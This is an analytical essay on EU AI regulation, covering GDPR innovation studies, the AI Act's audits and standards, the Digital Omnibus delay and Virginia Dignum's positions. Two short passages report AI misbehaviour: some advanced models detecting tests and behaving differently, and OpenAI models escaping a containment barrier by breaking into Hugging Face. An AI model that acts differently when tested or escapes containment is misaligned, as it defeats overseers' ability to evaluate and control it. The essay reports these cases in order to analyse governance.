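The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no direct evidence of their effect on innovation. The closest precedent economists have studied is the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019.

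They reasoned as follows. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue, *r*, is greater than the cost of developing it, *C₀*. The GDPR raises the cost to *C₁* and reduces revenue by *Δ*, because developers can do less with users' data. The developer now launches the app only if *r* − *Δ* is greater than *C₁*. Losing only bad apps would do little harm, but developers can't predict success well, so some of the apps they abandon would have been popular.

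Their results fit this account. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell by nearly as much, which suggests that consumers lost good apps along with bad ones. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the fall in launches would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

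They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. Of these, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected in *Response* that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's own clean-up of its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no similar drop. It lost about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and about 10% over the following quarters, as part of a decline that had begun in 2016.

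The objection badly weakens the figure for apps that left. It weakens the figure for new launches less, although Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and changes to its search results may explain part of that fall too. Apple's store is also an imperfect control, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it probably had fewer marginal apps to lose. Google's clean-up can't explain why developers said in the survey that they had withdrawn apps because of the GDPR, and Kollnig and Binns themselves accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. It is fair to conclude that the GDPR prevented some new apps, though probably fewer than the headline figures imply.

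Research on investment found a similar effect. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, whose work Janßen and colleagues cite, compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States. They found that, relative to the US, investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect and put less money into each. Their study covers only the short run, so it does not show whether investment recovered later.

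Dignum could reply that the number of apps is the wrong measure. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although Janßen and colleagues attribute part of that to an earlier trend. Almost all the surveyed developers who sold data to third parties also reported lower revenue. Privacy law is meant to have these effects. But the steppingstone argument also implies that developers will come up with better alternatives, and the study doesn't show many new privacy-friendly apps replacing the missing ones.

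The AI Act may affect innovation differently from the GDPR. The GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, whereas the Act's heaviest duties apply to a list of sensitive uses. The Act should therefore affect fewer products but cost more for each.

### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Critics of EU regulation often point to the results: there is no European Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. But Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that digital regulation is not the reason. She gives four others:

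- The EU's digital market is still fragmented, so a successful company in one country can't easily expand into the rest.
- Capital markets are less developed, and growing companies struggle to raise money.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure more heavily, which discourages people from taking risks.
- The EU has no active policy to attract skilled immigrants.

The dates support her. Google was already nineteen years old when the GDPR took effect, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years before the AI Act entered into force, so neither law can explain why those companies started in America. Draghi also thought Europe's problems went far beyond regulation, and called for at least €750 billion a year in additional investment. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) agree with Bradford that AI rules are not the main obstacle for European startups and blame bureaucracy instead. Uuk works for the Future of Life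 Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but Tamkivi is a venture investor with money in such startups.

Bradford's reply shows that strict digital rules are probably not the main cause of the gap between Europe and the United States, but they could still be a minor one. Her four causes could account for nearly all of the gap even if the GDPR also stopped thousands of developers from launching apps. A comparison of two economies is therefore not enough to support her claim that the problem does not lie in the choice to regulate.

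Her point about fragmentation does support the 2023 signatories' argument. Without the AI Act, companies might well have faced up to 27 national AI laws instead of none, and a single EU law would be cheaper to follow. But that benefit depends on national authorities applying the Act in the same way, and the number of regulators Draghi counted is a reason to doubt that they will.

### Can, usually or must

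The evidence supports the claim that regulation *can* help innovation. Efficiency rules created a market for better lamps, and guaranteed prices did the same for solar power. In each case the government set a clear target or paid for results. Herbosch also concludes in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that how regulation is designed matters. He thinks neither sweeping regulation nor no regulation serves innovation well, and recommends cheap procedural safeguards built on existing law.

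The evidence here does not show that regulation usually helps innovation. Dignum offers three examples and an analogy, and the studies of the GDPR suggest some harm, at least in the short run. In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), the management professor Philip Meissner says that the AI Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI." The other causes Bradford identifies may explain that, but it is hardly evidence that the Act has succeeded.

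The letter's claim that innovation can flourish *only* through regulation is false. Researchers invented the blue LED without a law that required it, and OpenAI built ChatGPT before there was an AI Act. Dignum's version in *The AI Paradox*, that responsible innovation needs regulation, is harder to refute, partly because it depends on what "responsible" means. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Brando and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar question in its title. If only products that respect people's rights count as innovation, then by definition a law that removes other products can't reduce innovation, but this won't reassure a small company with a large compliance bill. As an empirical claim, Dignum's version is too strong, since fair trade, for example, relies on voluntary standards. It is most plausible where responsible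 behaviour is expensive and buyers can't see it, as when a hiring tool's maker spends months testing for discrimination and loses the sale to a cheaper competitor that did no such testing.

Dignum's best defence may be in the Carnegie Council interview, where she asks why anyone wants the speed. Supporters of the AI Act who share her view can admit that it will prevent or delay some products, and argue that fairer decisions about jobs and loans are worth it. They would then have to show that the Act makes those decisions fairer, which nobody can test until the high-risk duties apply.

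## Audits, standards and democratic oversight

A duty to test a hiring tool protects applicants only if the tests are good and someone can catch companies that skip them. In 2023, Dignum asked for transparency and explainability, audits of deployers, and perhaps expertise for users. The Act has a counterpart to each, though usually a milder one.

### Her demands beside the Act's duties

Under Article 13 of the Act, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The maker of the hiring tool can probably meet this requirement with instructions that explain what the score measures, how accurate it is and when it is likely to be wrong. The model itself may still be too complicated for anyone to explain. Dignum didn't elaborate, but if she meant that a system's inner workings must be explainable, she asked for more than the Act requires,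 and many current models would fail. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include transparency, and a European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2026), cites research in which Luca Holst and colleagues call for a definition.

Transparency also works better for some systems than for others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, but any competent statistician could check it if the company published it. The most advanced models are harder to inspect because some of them can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even full access may mislead an inspector. Few products on the Act's high-risk list have this problem yet, so Dignum's demand is still sensible for a CV-ranking tool.

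Dignum asked for audits of the organisations that deploy AI, but the Act's pre-sale checks apply to the provider. The Act does not require an audit of the retailer in the hiring example, although an authority may investigate it, most likely after a complaint.

In *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a post on her blog Thinking in Public, Dignum describes three scandals that show why she worries about deployers. Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an automated risk system. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. In each case, she argues, people deployed software "without oversight or recourse".

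These examples are powerful, but the AI Act would not have covered most of them. Robodebt averaged people's incomes, and the Post Office ran an ordinary accounting system. Neither system inferred anything in the Act's sense, so only the Dutch system, which learned from earlier cases, would clearly count as AI. Dignum's best evidence for auditing deployers therefore also supports the wider law that her spreadsheet argument implied.

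Audits can fail too. The Post Office hired outside investigators in 2012, received their first report of problems in 2013 and ended their contract in 2015. An auditor who can't compel the organisation to act needs a way to take the findings to an authority that can. Dignum has not specified who would do the auditing or what would happen after a bad result.

The Act comes closest to Dignum's position on expertise, because it requires human overseers to be competent, but her comparison with driving licences would go further. A public authority tests every driver and can take the licence away, whereas under the Act a retailer that uses AI to rank CVs decides whether its own recruiter is competent to oversee the system. Requiring a state licence for that recruiter seems excessive. The idea is more natural for radiologists who use AI to read scans, and they already need a licence to practise.

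### Who checks the product before sale

Dignum's comparison with medicines raises the question of who judges the tests. A drug company runs its own trials, but it can't sell the drug until a public agency has examined the results and approved it.

The provider of the hiring tool needs no such approval. Under the Act's internal procedure, it checks its own quality management system, compares the tool's technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The same procedure applies to every area on the Annex III list except biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider of biometric systems may check itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Medical devices and other products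 that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law still need one.

The approach comes from EU product law, which treats the manufacturer as "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure" because it knows the design. That is a good reason for manufacturers to do the testing, but not for skipping outside review of the results before sale. Drug companies also know their products better than regulators do, yet regulators still review their results. A provider that finds a modest bias in its tool a week before launch has a motive to call it acceptable.

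Outside review of AI is possible. Rost reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology, and rates accountability under that system as strong. But most of those devices do one narrow job with a checkable answer, such as detecting a tumour, whereas people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like. The agency had not authorised any generative AI devices.

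Europe also lacks the assessors. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing companies, said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities (quoted in Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Without those authorities, no one can approve the assessors, known as notified bodies. Most of these are private firms that the provider chooses and pays, so they are much less independent than a medicines agency.

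The Commission can gradually extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors. Dignum has not asked for this. Her remark about medicines, read strictly, is a call for tests, which the Act requires. She did not specify who should judge them. If she meant that a public body should approve AI before sale, she was asking for a much stricter law than the one she welcomed.

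### How standards turn duties into tests

An engineer needs measures to test whether the hiring tool's training data are "sufficiently representative" or biased. Harmonised standards are meant to supply them. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these standards. Committees of experts write the drafts, national standards bodies vote on them, and the Commission publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty.

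Using the standards is voluntary, but most companies will prefer to use them because a provider that relies on its own reading of "sufficiently representative" risks a dispute with an authority that reads it differently.

An example shows why critics think this hands political choices to engineers. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 25/30, or about 0.83. A standard that accepts any ratio above 0.8 would pass the tool, and one that requires 0.9 would fail it. Another standard might ignore these rates and compare how often the tool mistakenly rejects well-qualified men and women. Mathematics can't settle which test is right, because the answer depends on how much inequality people are willing to accept. If the standard only requires the provider to pick a threshold and write it down, the provider makes the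 political choice.

The critics mainly object to who takes part in setting standards. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of technical meetings, which most consumer groups can't afford. Parliament has no binding veto over the finished standard. Readers have usually had to buy standards, often for several hundred euros each. In 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a toy safety case that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. Some lawyers also doubt that the EU can legally delegate decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

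These worries seem overdone for logging or cybersecurity. Engineers know more about these subjects than members of parliament, and the Commission can reject a bad standard or write "common specifications" of its own. The critics are largely right about discrimination, and it would be better for lawmakers to set at least the minimum there. Having no standards would be worse, since every provider would choose its own measure of fairness.

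Dignum has written very little about audits, standards or democratic oversight. She listed technical standards among other instruments in 2022, and her 2023 essay mentions them once, among the rules that already apply to AI. She does not appear to have discussed who should write the standards.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

CEN and CENELEC did not finish the standards on time. They were due well before August 2026, when the duties for hiring tools and other Annex III systems were to start. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop", Kroet reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI that November. Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it entered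 into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The official explanation, in the second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
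| Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

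The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this is still a legal obligation, but that a company does not have to guarantee a particular level of literacy for each person. The recitals justify the change as relief for smaller companies in particular. The change moves the law further from Dignum's idea of a driving licence.

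Another amendment could help with the audits Dignum wanted. Testing a hiring tool for ethnic discrimination usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to test for bias under strict safeguards, and the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers. As a deployer, the retailer may now be able to run a proper bias test itself, though the amendment doesn't require it to.

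The AI Office gained the most power. Since 2 August 2026 it has had exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its powers over all these systems include inspecting companies, ordering them to keep data and accepting binding commitments. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including policing, border control, courts and most AI in banks. Central enforcement should reduce the risk of conflicting decisions about the biggest companies, which might otherwise deal with 27 authorities with very unequal resources. It also gives a great deal of power to part of the Commission, an executive body with industrial policies to promote.

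Supporters of the delay argued that companies shouldn't have to obey rules whose practical meaning nobody has settled. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the need to postpone the high-risk duties "widely acknowledged". In a press release on the same day, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), it asked for a quick postponement followed by a separate, more thorough reform. The Omnibus did give machinery makers a structural change by moving AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and into machinery law.

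More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer association BEUC, had opposed any delay in a July 2025 letter. According to Kroet, they saw no "credible evidence" that a delay would be necessary or effective. When the proposal came out, BEUC called it deregulation for the benefit of Big Tech, and Finance Watch warned that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Armangau also quotes the lawyer Francine Cunningham, who pointed out that the omnibus procedure bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations.

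The effects of the delay will last longer than sixteen months. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so a hiring tool sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. This is probably the best argument against postponement, though it does not appear in any of the statements above.

Critics of the Act's complexity were also unhappy with the Omnibus. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She writes that standards are still unfinished and that, because they apply across sectors, one that works in healthcare may be nearly meaningless in policing. Notified bodies are still scarce. She considers the delay a missed chance to fix the law's design and adds that uncertainty favours companies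 with the money and lawyers to cope with it.

On balance a delay was reasonable, because the EU had failed to supply the standards and authorities the law depends on. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them in December 2027, and a second postponement would be hard to defend to those that had prepared twice.

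Dignum has made no known statement in English on the Omnibus, though she may have commented in Swedish, Dutch or Portuguese. None of the twelve posts she published in *Thinking in Public* between late January and mid-September 2026 has the Omnibus in its title. Her earlier texts could support either position. In 2023 she wanted concrete legal steps "now", but she also feared that legislation would become a burden on development, and duties without standards are a fair example of such a burden. She could consistently accept a delay used to finish the standards and reject one that only postpones the duties, but this is an inference and she may disagree.

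### Control over the people who build AI

Dignum's practical demands stem from her worry about losing control over the companies that build AI. She thinks talk of machines taking over hides this problem, and in the September 2026 post on Thinking in Public, she objects that such headlines suggest "a will that does not exist". People grant an AI agent the computing power, money and access rights it needs. She compares keeping control to road safety, where governments can enforce a limit of 30 km/h outside a school even though engineers can build cars that reach 300.

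The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did escape, so Dignum goes too far when she writes that "Agents do not escape" and that reports of scheming come from constructed tests. Her point about responsibility still holds, since OpenAI ran the test and built the barrier that failed. But she attributes such failures to an absence of limits, and in this case a limit existed and failed. Better governance would have to include better containment, which is both a technical and a political problem.

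Her criticism of published extinction probabilities has a similar weakness. She is right that nobody has the data to calibrate a figure of 10% or 20%, but nobody can show that the risk is negligible without such data either, so the lack of data doesn't justify ignoring the risk. She accepts that AI-assisted biological weapons are a real risk "worth managing", and regards that risk as a matter of what people do with tools and who grants access to them.

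In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum complained that policymakers treat AI like the weather, checking the forecast and deciding whether to take an umbrella, when in fact a very small group of people is choosing what to build and could choose not to build it. This is a useful correction to fatalism, but companies may only be able to make that choice together, since one that stops can expect its rivals to continue. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort. Dignum titled her reply "Pacing is not direction", which fits her earlier view that the public should decide where AI is going as well as how fast.

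She also wants people harmed by AI to have a voice. Her clearest statement of this concerns a papal encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, not the AI Act. She told the Carnegie Council that the Vatican had involved theologians, philosophers and the AI company Anthropic, but had left "very little space for civil society", for people harmed by AI and for the data workers behind the systems. The complaint would apply equally to the committees that write harmonised standards, but she has not made that connection. The Act's rights to complain and to receive an explanation apply only after a decision, long after the important choices about the system were made.

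National or European rules aren't enough on their own, because companies develop and sell AI across borders. In the 2023 essay, Dignum called for international coordination and cited as an example the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that lets countries refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms. The treaty is a mixed precedent because some of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, including the United States and Argentina, never joined it. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have a much larger gap in coverage.

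The UN advisory body she belonged to set out its proposals in the September 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. It is a joint text, so readers can't tell which ideas were hers. The members found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. They recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund and a training network for poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office within the UN. They also proposed an exchange where standards bodies, companies and civil society would compare technical standards and look for gaps. This proposal is the closest thing to a position on standards-making that carries Dignum's name.

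The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, of which Dignum was a member, considered an international agency with powers of inspection and decided not to recommend one yet. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can inform governments but cannot inspect or fine companies.
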